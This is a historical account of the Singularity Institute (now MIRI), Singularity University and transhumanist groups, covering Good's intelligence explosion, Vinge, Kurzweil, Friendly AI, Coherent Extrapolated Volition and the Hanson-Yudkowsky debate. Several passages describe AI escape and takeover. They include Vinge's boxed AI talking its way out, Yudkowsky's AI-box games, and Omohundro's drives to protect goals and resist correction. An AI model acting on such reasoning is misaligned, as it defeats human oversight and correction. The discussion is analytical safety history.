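# The Singularity Institute, Singularity University and the organisations of AI futurism

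## The Singularity idea and the first groups around it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Singularity University are two American organisations named after the prediction that machine intelligence will one day surpass human intelligence, and that change will then become too fast or too strange to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded the Institute as a nonprofit in 2000. It first aimed to bring the event about, but later warned that superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could destroy humanity. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University (SU) in 2008. SU is not an accredited university, and it has been a for-profit company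 since about 2013. It sold training in fast-moving technologies, mostly to people who hoped to profit from them.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument underneath the Institute's work is older than either organisation. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The filmmaker James Barrat reprints the central passage in a chapter about Good's life, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. It has four steps:

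1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

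The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which is weaker than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. It shows that a second machine could be better than the first, but not how much better, or that the third will be as easy to find as the second. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out, and the total from one initial improvement is 1/(1 − *k*), which is two improvements' worth at *k* = 0.5 and ten at *k* = 0.9. If *k* is 1 or above, the process continues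 until something physical stops it. Good gave no estimate of anything like *k*, and people who accept all his definitions can still disagree about it. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a feedback loop in AI software from the much slower loops that also need better chip designs or new chip factories.

People who quote Good tend to leave out the proviso in step 4, as Barrat points out, but it determines whether the argument supports haste or caution. Good later reversed his own view. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He had the same mechanism in mind but had lost confidence that anyone would be in a position to control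 it.

The name "singularity", which Good did not use, spread through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. Vinge saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that once minds better than ours drive progress, they will make still better minds, faster, and human models of the future will no longer be useful.

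Vinge credited the word "singularity" to John von Neumann. In 1958 a colleague had paraphrased von Neumann as speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting faster and faster, whereas Vinge meant superhuman minds. Vinge thought that without them the world would merely get a glut of riches it could not absorb.

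The Institute's founders inherited several arguments from Vinge. He thought that confining a superhuman machine would fail. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. He also thought strict built-in rules would fail, because a machine safe enough to trust would be less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. A government ban would likewise only ensure that somebody else got there first. The captive in the locked house has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running at higher speed. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human differs from a dog, and a dog could not think like a human however much extra time it had.

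Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes. Writers in this field now call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But Vinge was less fatalistic than his abstract suggests. He allowed that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. He also thought people could still set the initial conditions. He suggested working on amplifying human intelligence through better networks, interfaces and human-computer teams, although he admitted that he could not show this to be safer.

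Kurzweil brought the word to its largest audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He put it at about 2045, which gave people a date to prepare for. He reached that date by extending exponential trends in computing and other technologies, under what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Vinge's account, humans lose their place at the centre of events, whereas Kurzweil expected them to merge with the superhuman machines and be carried along.

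### Three meanings, and what each one asks people to do

By 2007 the differences had become irritating. In a short essay for the Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The core claim of "accelerating change" is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so our linear intuitions underestimate how much the future will differ from the present. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow forecasters to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is this school's main advocate. The core claim of Vinge's "event horizon" is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know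 what it would do. The third school is the intelligence explosion, where Yudkowsky placed Good and himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar magnitude (*k* > 1), like a chain of fissions in a critical mass, until superintelligence arrives.

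Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to 2099 means predicting a future that is unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds much faster than ours take it over, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. His argument seems right, though the strong event horizon claim is probably the weakest of the three, since someone who cannot guess a chess champion's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

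The three meanings lead to different work. If the curves are smooth and the dates knowable, nobody has to direct what happens, and the useful things to do are to forecast, to teach people what is coming, and to start companies at the right moment. That is close to a description of SU. If an intelligence explosion is coming, most of what matters may depend on how its builders design one machine, and the time to study that design is before the machine exists. On that view, it makes sense to set up a small research group rather than a business school. Vinge's horizon gives the least guidance, because it makes planning for what comes afterwards pointless. It leaves only the period beforehand to work on, which is roughly where his proposals about interfaces fit.

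None of this is a strict deduction, and Yudkowsky had earlier denied something like it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) held that beliefs about the Singularity "shouldn't make such a large difference to our actions". He thought a person who expected only very fast economic growth should divide his efforts in about the same way as one who expected the whole planet to become computers. That is easier to believe when everyone plans to make the event happen sooner than when the question is whether it will kill people, since the answer depends a good deal on which event one has in mind.

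The Institute eventually settled on one meaning of the term. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from within the Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. In general usage, the term never acquired a single agreed meaning. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk claimed in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, neither had defined it, so he had to consider several definitions, including Good's and Kurzweil's, before disagreeing with them.

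### The Extropians and their neighbours

The first people to organise around these ideas were mostly transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) is the fullest short account of them, though it may be biased because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was himself a participant. It describes separate circles in the 1970s and 1980s for life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), space colonies and other interests, with no common worldview.

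K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year Drexler published his book on machines that would build things atom by atom. The institute aimed to prepare the world for that technology and work towards its safe introduction. It was an early model for a nonprofit devoted to the safety of something nobody had yet built. Its history was also a warning, because when nanotechnology later attracted billions of dollars, little of the work fitted Drexler's vision, and the mainstream of the field tried to distance itself from him.

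The Extropians did more to bring people together. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, using a made-up word for the opposite of entropy. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his own version emphasised "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". His version was clearly libertarian at first, with "spontaneous order" among its principles, though he later replaced that with "open society". The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list probably mattered most. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The quality varied, "putting it mildly", but the best threads were in some respects well ahead of anything in print. The economist Robin Hanson, later Yudkowsky's co-blogger, was a regular.

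Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly in reaction. They wanted an academically respectable body that was open to transhumanists of all political views and free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries and was run entirely by volunteers. The association nevertheless overlapped heavily with the Extropy Institute, which contributed material to the first version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, adopted by the association in 2001. The FAQ's many contributors included More and Yudkowsky.

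Not all these people believed in the Singularity. According to Bostrom, some transhumanists thought it likely, while others expected that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden change. They were not all optimists either. In an essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom wrote that transhumanism does not entail technological optimism, since the misuse of future technology could cause harm as extreme as the extinction of intelligent life. Some transhumanists were thus concerned about existential risk well before it became the Institute's main subject.

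John Smart's views were closer to Kurzweil's. His Acceleration Studies Foundation held conferences on accelerating change, and in 2007 Yudkowsky listed him under the school of that name. But Smart also joined arguments in Yudkowsky's circle, including one about what its members should call themselves.

### "Singularitarian"

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. This definition required only an opinion, not any work towards a singularity. Yudkowsky later adopted the word with Plus's permission and changed its meaning. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, a message sent to the Extropians' forum in April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list and said he would approve each subscriber. He published the *Principles* in January 2000 and revised them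 in 2001.

Under the new definition, a Singularitarian believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and works to that end". Yudkowsky gave rough numbers for the effort, with 25% for helping when an occasion turns up, 50% for looking for occasions, and 80% for planning and creating them. The Singularity also had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, which excluded prophecy and ritual, and it had to be for everyone. A person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Yudkowsky did not require altruism, however, and a person who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity could still be a Singularitarian if he expected to die too.

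Under this definition, a Singularitarian in 2000 was someone trying to bring about superhuman intelligence. The text presents "the creation of the Singularity Institute" as a future point when there might be more to do. The movement was small, and people came to it through transhumanism. Worley wrote *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas and told everyone else to learn them first. In September 2000, after Smart had asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians", an outsider who belonged to the Extropians' list jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian.

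In 2005 Kurzweil adopted the word "singularitarian" and gave it a third sense, someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. A person can meet this definition by reading a book or taking a course, with no obligation to build anything.

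## What the Singularity Institute set out to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. The Atkinses provided the first funding. MIRI, as the institute is now called, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though it now wants AI development to stop. The founders worried about human extinction, but they expected something other than AI to cause it.

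### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had proposed such an institute seven months earlier. It would build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Yudkowsky would count the project a success once at least one smarter-than-human mind had enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure meant any event that sterilised the Earth. He thought the most likely cause was a war fought with Drexler's nanotechnology, so AI had to come first. He set a target of 2010 but would have preferred 2005. He thought these dates were probably the deadline, though not the most likely dates for AI.

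He also did not think a private team could do it alone, because a mind was too complex to build on any budget such a team could realistically raise. The work would have to spread across volunteers and companies, as work on the Web had. The Institute would first release a new programming language called Flare, a fairly conventional project meant to win it contacts and credibility. It would then publish the core of an AI as open-source software, and outside programmers could add modules about particular subjects, such as cash flow.

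Early versions would not try to replace human experts, a promise that had ruined AI ventures before. They would help programmers write and debug software. By Yudkowsky's figure, computing took half of all capital spending in the United States, so a useful saving there could pay for a whole AI industry. That industry would supply the skills and money for the seed AI itself, which he called Elisson. (Programming did become one of the first large markets for AI, though with systems that work nothing like this design.)

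For the final stage, Yudkowsky (1999) had imagined in October 1999, in *>H: The next 100 months*, that the Institute would borrow the planet's spare computing time in July 2007 and announce, in deliberately dull language, that it was testing an AI. By January he had given up the idea of running the program across the internet, because such a public target would invite protest and regulation. Instead, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer available, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human ability to well above it, since each gain would make it better at programming itself. It would then develop nanotechnology, probably within days and ideally in a laboratory in the Institute's basement. Tiny machines would multiply in secret until they could disable the world's nuclear weapons. If legislators interfered beforehand,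 the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground.

The seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", which Yudkowsky regarded as the point of building it. This plan included little about the AI's goals.

Within eight months, by 1 September 2000, he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. A private research team would now build the seed AI in three stages, instead of the Institute developing it in the open, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the old route as a fallback. He based the change on a revised theory of how minds work rather than on a working program. Under the new theory, the job seemed to need fewer resources.

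### A theory of minds and a language to write them in

That theory was *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky (1998) had announced the first version in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* as a "fairly massive tome", about half complete. Max More had prompted him to write it by questioning whether human-level AI would lead to a more intelligent AI.

The design divided a mind into modules for particular domains, joined by a shared model of the world and by general machinery for causes and goals. Each module had to represent things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a purpose, and invent a design that meets a goal. Yudkowsky thought the natural domain for an AI was source code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer resembles a blind painter who works pixel by pixel.

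In May 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). Two years later, he proposed a different theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). It divided intelligence into five levels, running from code through senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation, but neither theory led to a working AI.

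Flare got a little further, in that the board appointed a project leader, Dmitriy Myshkin, in July 2001. The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The Singularity Institute (2001) presented Flare as the first "annotative" programming language. Programs and their data would both be written in XML, a text format that lets anyone add labelled elements to existing material without breaking it. An AI written in Flare could then inspect and alter its own source code more easily. In the foreword to *Goals of Flare* (2001), headed "Earth needs Flare", the Institute promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle.

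The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project on the timeline, and he had wanted to start with it because a small organisation needs early successes. Giving up on the part it had expected to be routine ought to have lowered the Institute's confidence about the rest.

### From no rules to Friendly AI

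Yudkowsky at first held that nobody should give an AI goals it could not discard. In September 1998 another subscriber to the Extropians' list suggested building long-term rational self-interest into AIs. Yudkowsky replied that "there should be no basic rules at all", and that a rule the AI could not have reached by pure logic would drive it insane. That December he put the chance of reaching "paradise" through imposed goals at 1%.

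Bostrom objected in February 1999 that a being with a fundamental value does not, by definition, want to change it. Yudkowsky answered that posthuman minds would find their own goals whatever they started with. He reasoned roughly as follows. Suppose a machine gives probability *p* to there being a truly right thing to do, and 1 − *p* to nothing mattering. If nothing matters, every option has the same value, so that case doesn't affect the comparison between options. The expected difference in value between options A and B is then *p* × (the real worth of A − the real worth of B), so the machine should choose whichever is really better, even if *p* is very small. More intelligent machines would be better at identifying that option, so he concluded that safeguards against a change of goals could only get in the way.

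The arithmetic is correct, but it would only influence a machine that already aims to do what is right. A machine built to make paperclips could be quite unsure about ethics and still keep making them. That was in effect Bostrom's objection. The idea behind it, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, was later named the orthogonality thesis.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) no longer assumed that an AI would develop good goals on its own. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. This ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because such methods would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. It would have to keep its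 goals even when it was able to change them.

He still rejected fixed commands of the kind Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so a designed mind need not have it, and that there was little sense in preparing for a slave revolt. He worried more about the designers' own mistakes. As part of his remedy, the AI would treat its programmers' written goals as evidence of what they meant, so that a correction would be useful information. Ideally it would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had got it wrong.

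He was more hopeful than he would be three years later. He considered a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. He replied that the story alarms people only because they can all tell that this behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how they can tell might need no compromises in its design. He thought both regulation and relinquishment (deciding not to develop the technology) were mistakes.

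Yudkowsky also had to decide what Friendliness should consist of. He had been working with an informal morality based on life, truth and joy. In June 2002 he explained that people may legitimately disagree about these values, as when somebody says "I want to die", so he had turned to what people themselves would want.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed this into a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew better, which is box B.

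Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work this out for all of humanity. It would estimate what people would wish for if they had more knowledge, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had longer to develop together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed, and three quantities would limit how far it went:

- **Spread** measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is.
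- **Muddle** measures how far the wish contradicts itself.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he or she is now.

A firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so agreement was not a majority vote. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Nobody knows whether human wishes would converge under such treatment. Yudkowsky proposed that if they were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely", but this depends heavily on the AI noticing the problem.

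He thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a goal that would not lead it to wipe out humanity by default was hardest of all. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The Riemann story of 2001 had the same form, but he now cited such outcomes as examples of what his own side had yet to prevent.

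He thought it would be easier to build an AI that wiped out humanity than to build a Friendly one. People would only have to try combinations of techniques until one began improving itself, whether or not they understood why it worked. Faster computers would help with this but not with Friendliness.

Yudkowsky expected the details to become outdated quickly. He called his three measures ad hoc and joked that the essay would be good until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, though he had one within two days. The Institute never implemented the proposal. From 2013, MIRI researched mathematical foundations, a much earlier step than deciding what to ask a superintelligence to do.

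### When the goal became a warning

The Institute's official mission changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's opinions. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the successive versions of the mission statement, mostly from tax filings. Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can handle intellectual work in general rather than one specialised task.

| Period | Stated mission | What changed |
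|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The mission is to build the AI |
| From 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | "Safe" and "stable" replace "Friendly" |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to foster a research community, and to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology | Theory and other researchers come in, and human survival appears for the first time |
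| 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", by research, publicity and advice, and by building one "as necessary" | Somebody else may build the AI |

In 2013 the organisation still had not renounced building a superintelligence, though it had moved the idea to the end of the list. The word "Friendly" in the first row does not show that the founders already had that idea in July 2000, because a charity files its tax return after the year it covers.

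MIRI dates Yudkowsky's recognition of the problem to 2000–2003 and says that most of its research then moved to what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky had made an AI's goals the central design problem by June 2001, and by May 2004 he was writing as if extinction would happen unless someone prevented it. Many summaries put the turn in 2005, but none of the main texts supports that as the date of a change of mind.

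In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That year it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky contributed chapters to a book on global catastrophic risks. An outsider could reasonably have first noticed the Institute's concern with risk that year.

The start of MIRI's range is harder to check. In September 2000 Yudkowsky was still defending his 1998 text on goal systems against a critic, but according to the *Timeline*, that month's version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* already dealt with keeping an AI's original goals intact while it improves itself. A draft of *Creating Friendly AI* followed in April 2001. MIRI's dates therefore fit Yudkowsky's beliefs, while 2005 fits the Institute's visible activities.

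### Why a small project might matter

By 2004 Yudkowsky had the elements of an argument that a handful of people should attempt all this. He thought self-improvement would be fast, so the first system to take off would outpace all others, and insight might matter more than money. That system would probably have goals that took no account of people. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) later argued more generally that harmless goals do not make an AI harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. On this argument there would be no second try, because nobody could correct a system that was more capable than its makers and inclined to resist correction.

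If all of that is right, the outcome depends on who builds the first self-improving AI and whether they have understood its goals. A small group with the right theory could do more good than a large one without it, but it would have to hurry, because faster computers keep reducing the skill needed to build a dangerous AI. The argument is uncomfortable to act on because it gives any group that is sure of its theory a reason to race, probably in private.

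One possible safeguard is to keep the AI confined while people study it. Yudkowsky tested this twice in 2002 by playing a confined AI in conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out, as did another in 2005. The results suggest that a human gatekeeper can't be relied on to keep an AI confined, but he kept the conversations secret, and three volunteers are little evidence of how often a real AI would succeed.

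### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson attacked the claim about speed. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both had taken part in the Extropians' discussion of Vinge ten years earlier, from which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) selected posts. In the debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist with a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another so quickly that the company could work in isolation for a while and then overtake the world economy.

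Hanson agreed that tools help improve other tools, sometimes in cycles, and that a lucky combination can improve very quickly. But he thought these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. His closest real example of such a company was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better ones. The tools were remarkable, but the laboratory did not gain a large lead over everyone else, because most of what it needed still came from outside. Hanson expected AI projects to depend on one another in the same way, by trading and copying improvements. If so, the first project would have no decisive lead, and the case for a small team that gets everything right in advance would mostly disappear.

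Yudkowsky replied that all these cycles had involved the same human brain. Better tools let people work faster but did not redesign their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the inventor. As an example of how much a change in brains can matter, he cited the fairly small one between chimpanzees and humans, which had enormous consequences. Hanson attributed more of that difference to culture, which lets people build on one another's discoveries, and so again to many contributors.

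Hanson also disliked the argument's effect on people who accepted it. If one project will decide everything, its members may come to treat everyone outside it as an opponent in a total war. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* he pointed to his plan for the AI to follow the wishes of humanity at large. He added that he was strongly individualistic, and that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. This answers a charge of bad intentions, but outsiders would still have to trust the project to carry out the plan.

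Hanson's history is better evidence against one project pulling ahead than against sudden growth, since his three bursts are examples of growth speeding up. Neither man could say how much further improvement a given gain in intelligence would bring. Good's argument also lacked this quantity, *k*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue and acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to formalise Good's thesis.

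### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, became the Institute's director of research in 2007. The Institute also backed OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, although it had given up open development for its own AI in 2000. In an October 2010 blog post, Goertzel objected to what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

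Goertzel accepted that there was some risk, but he did not think anyone at the Institute had argued convincingly that disaster was so likely. As he reconstructed their case, it relied on the idea that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He objected that developers would design an AGI rather than draw one at random, and would teach it and live with it while it was still fairly weak. He expected to learn more about safety from that than from theory worked out beforehand.

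In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2011) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, but they denied that the only alternative was to throttle AGI development. They argued that developers could improve the odds by building in a capacity to learn ethics, teaching ethics in stages suited to the system's development, giving the system a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping the early steps of self-improvement relatively slow.

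Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already contained a reply to the point about random minds. The smiley-face AI's makers train it on a goal that sounds kind, rather than picking it at random, and it learns a similar goal that happens to be fatal. Omohundro's drives are also supposed to appear in any design, including a well-meant one. So careful teaching by the developers is not enough.

Goertzel's doubt about proof is more convincing. The Institute's argument, if it works, shows that developers must get an AI's goals right, but not that a proof is the only way to do so. His own programme has a different weakness, which is that it needs a period when the AGI is able enough to learn ethics but still weak enough to correct. The length of that period depends on the rate of self-improvement, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had been unable to settle.

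## How the Institute recruited readers and researchers

Goertzel could argue with the Institute about its own subject because he had spent years trying to build AI. Few other people could, and the Institute had trouble finding any who would join it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* mentions an April 2003 update in which Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. In the end, much of that recruiting happened through blog posts.

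### From SL4 to LessWrong

Yudkowsky sent that update to SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. He had kept futuristic debate off his earlier Singularitarian list, which was limited to practical projects. SL4 welcomed such debate, but not from beginners. In a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky explained that the list usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

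Critics could argue with the Institute on SL4. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI critique*, attacked its guidelines on Friendly AI, partly because he thought its account of intelligence left out how a mind models the world. The Institute replied, and a long argument followed on the list. The Institute also used SL4 to find volunteers. In May 2004 it posted an issue of *The SIAI Voice* (Singularity Institute, 2004) that listed recent donors, a volunteer meeting and openings for volunteers. But the list reached only people who had already found the subject and read a good deal about it.

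Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It was about errors in human judgement, a subject that interests many people who have never thought about superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky were its main writers until 2009. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts, known as the Sequences, about probability, evidence, self-deception and the philosophy of mind, and he regularly brought up AI. In February 2009 he founded LessWrong, a site where readers could publish their own posts, and he finished the Sequences there that April. The readers and writers who gathered around the two sites became known as the rationalist community.

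LessWrong depended on the Institute. As late as the winter of 2013, MIRI (2013) told donors that it maintained the site and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. The collected edition of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, is still offered to newcomers as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

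### Why an AI organisation taught reasoning

Yudkowsky turned to teaching because arguing directly for his cause had not worked. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that after "years of bogging down" he gave up and took on the job of "creating rationalists". Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, wrote in the outreach part of its *2013 in Review* that Yudkowsky's early appeals had drawn people who were interested in future technology but did not necessarily reason well, and that their replies to basic arguments, such as the orthogonality thesis, resembled free association. The Sequences instead attracted people who wanted to improve their own thinking, and in MIRI's experience these people were more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI.

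The lessons bore fairly directly on the Institute's appeal. Psychologists call it "scope insensitivity" when people will pay hardly more to prevent a large harm than a small one. Someone unaware of having this habit will tend to prefer a charity for sick kittens to one that claims to protect everybody who will ever live. Yudkowsky, who used roughly that example in 2011, thought the Institute could not compete for donations until its audience understood why the more appealing charity might be the wrong choice.

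MIRI used the term "inferential distance" for the gap between what a listener already believes and what it wanted to tell them. Suppose the case for its work has four unfamiliar steps, and a listener has a 70% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. About 24% of listeners would accept all four. If some months of reading raised the chance to 90% per step, about 66% would. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the number of people persuaded.

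The calculation gives the same result whether readers accept a step because they have learned to judge it or to trust the person making it, and MIRI's evidence doesn't show which is the case. The useful things Muehlhauser had in mind were mainly donations and research that furthered MIRI's mission, so a reader who studied the Sequences carefully and concluded that MIRI was wrong would have counted as a failure.

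Yudkowsky wrote that many of the people he trained would care about other causes, "and that's fine", and that advocates of each cause should sometimes keep quiet about its importance. Not everyone who read these blogs came to share his view. Hanson, who had done as much as anyone to build their audience, argued there against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Harry Potter and the donors

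Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015. It is a novel-length work of fan fiction that reworks J. K. Rowling's story to illustrate ideas from science and the study of reasoning. He wrote it as a private project, but MIRI kept him on salary while he worked on new chapters. In 2013 MIRI also gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, and online visits to that chapter were unusually high. Muehlhauser guessed from this that 100 to 400 people a month went on to the website after finishing the paperback.

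The best figures on what all this brought in come from the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and about 35 people answered:

| First contact with MIRI | Donors | Share of about 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong | 21 | 60% |
| The fan fiction | 4 | 11% |
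| Other sources | about 10 | about 29% |

This is the basis for the statement that the fan fiction was a first contact for at least four major donors. About 70% of those who replied first came across MIRI through some form of Yudkowsky's writing. The survey did not measure how many readers there were for each donor, and some of the 25 might have found MIRI another way.

Three months earlier, Muehlhauser had written that the fan fiction was the most common first contact he came across, ahead of the Sequences. The two findings are compatible, because he was describing people who had just begun to help with money or research. People who gave over $3,000 may well have been older and have found MIRI before the fan fiction existed. He had also warned that better data might change his conclusions.

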